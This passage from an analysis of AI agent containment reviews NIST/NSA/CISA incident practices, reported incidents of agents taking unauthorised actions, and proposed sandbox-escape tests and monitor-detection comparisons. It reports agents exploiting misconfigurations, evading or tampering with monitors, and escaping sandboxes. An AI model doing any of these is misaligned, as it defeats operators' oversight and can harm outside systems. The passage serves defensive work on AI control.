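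The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They recommend that both people and AI systems test the controls before use, but that AI systems do so only where an agent that strayed beyond the test couldn't harm critical systems. Organisations should also score the severity of incidents, run drills, and give outsiders a way to report an agent that has reached their systems.

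None of the ten items on technical controls requires particular hardware. A company could follow the advice on gateways using either a software proxy such as OpenShell's or a DPU, so the guidance doesn't settle the dispute between hardening and separate hardware.

Under the later practices, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises, operators should monitor the model, the software around it, the host and the network. They should also keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs, and treat a monitored model's output as a possible attack on the monitor. Before restarting after an incident, they should confirm that the repaired controls would have caught it, for example by replaying the agent's actions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering.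 A fail-closed gateway would carry out one such policy automatically.

NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices. They have no legal force, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the layers to be monitored don't include identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act. The system that receives an agent's request keeps its own log, which the host's kernel can't reach.

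### Evidence that would settle the disagreements

Better incident reports would help establish what kind of adversary an agent is. According to TechRadar, four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and the Mitiga co-founder's own count is probably over 80. Neither total separates agents that took control of a kernel from agents that misused ordinary permissions. If 70 of 80 cases involved only ordinary permissions, most companies should fix permissions first, but if 40 involved control of a host, hardware isolation would be more urgent. Past incidents could understate the danger from more capable models, so developers also need to test whether agents choose to evade monitoring. OpenAI has said it is developing such tests, though no test of agents can show whether a regulator should trust the company that owns the servers.

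Repeated escape tests could help resolve the dispute over software boundaries. Evaluators could give each new model the same time and computing budget against a fully patched sandbox, fix every flaw it finds, and start again. If successful escapes became rarer with each round, even with stronger models, defenders would be gaining. Failed attempts are informative only in large numbers. If a model fails to escape in all $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its escape rate is about $3/n$, so it takes about 300 straight failures to show that the rate is probably below 1%. The result would apply only to that model, budget and sandbox, and a single software update could change it.

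*Tether* (2026) addresses a similar problem partly by proof and partly by testing. It has machine-checked proofs for its policy engine, and it fuzzes its sandbox by feeding it many unusual inputs to find failures. It would be useful to record whether the flaws that agents later exploit are in the policy engine or the sandbox. If nearly all of them are in the sandbox, proving more policy code won't do much to prevent escapes.

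ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop thought conventional monitoring of networks and computers could miss changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. To measure how much an outside monitor misses, researchers could record the same harmful and harmless runs from inside and outside the host, then compare detection rates at the same false alarm rate. If the inside monitor caught 90% of harmful runs and the outside monitor 85%, moving the monitor off the host would reduce detection only slightly. If the outside monitor caught only 40%, there would be a strong argument for keeping a second monitor inside.

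An independent party should run that comparison. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that outside evaluators work inside an AI developer and test specific claims about its monitors, including that they cover every internal use, would detect a serious incident, and can be trusted. The proposal does not cover containment. To test that as well, evaluators could give a red team control of the host's kernel and measure how often the team completes a harmful action without triggering an alarm or a shutdown.

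Cost is partly a matter of measurement. Airlock's overheads and Sentry's speed claims both need independent trials on real workloads, which should count outages and staff time as well as processing speed. A company can then compare the cost with the expected benefit. If a safeguard costs $200,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious loss from 2% to 1%, it pays for itself when the loss would exceed

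$$\frac{\$200{,}000}{0.02 - 0.01} = \$20 \text{ million}.$$

A company that fears only a leaked customer database might decide that its potential loss is too small to justify the safeguard. A developer who thinks an escaped model could attack hospitals or power grids would estimate a far greater loss, and benchmarks of processing speed cannot resolve that difference.
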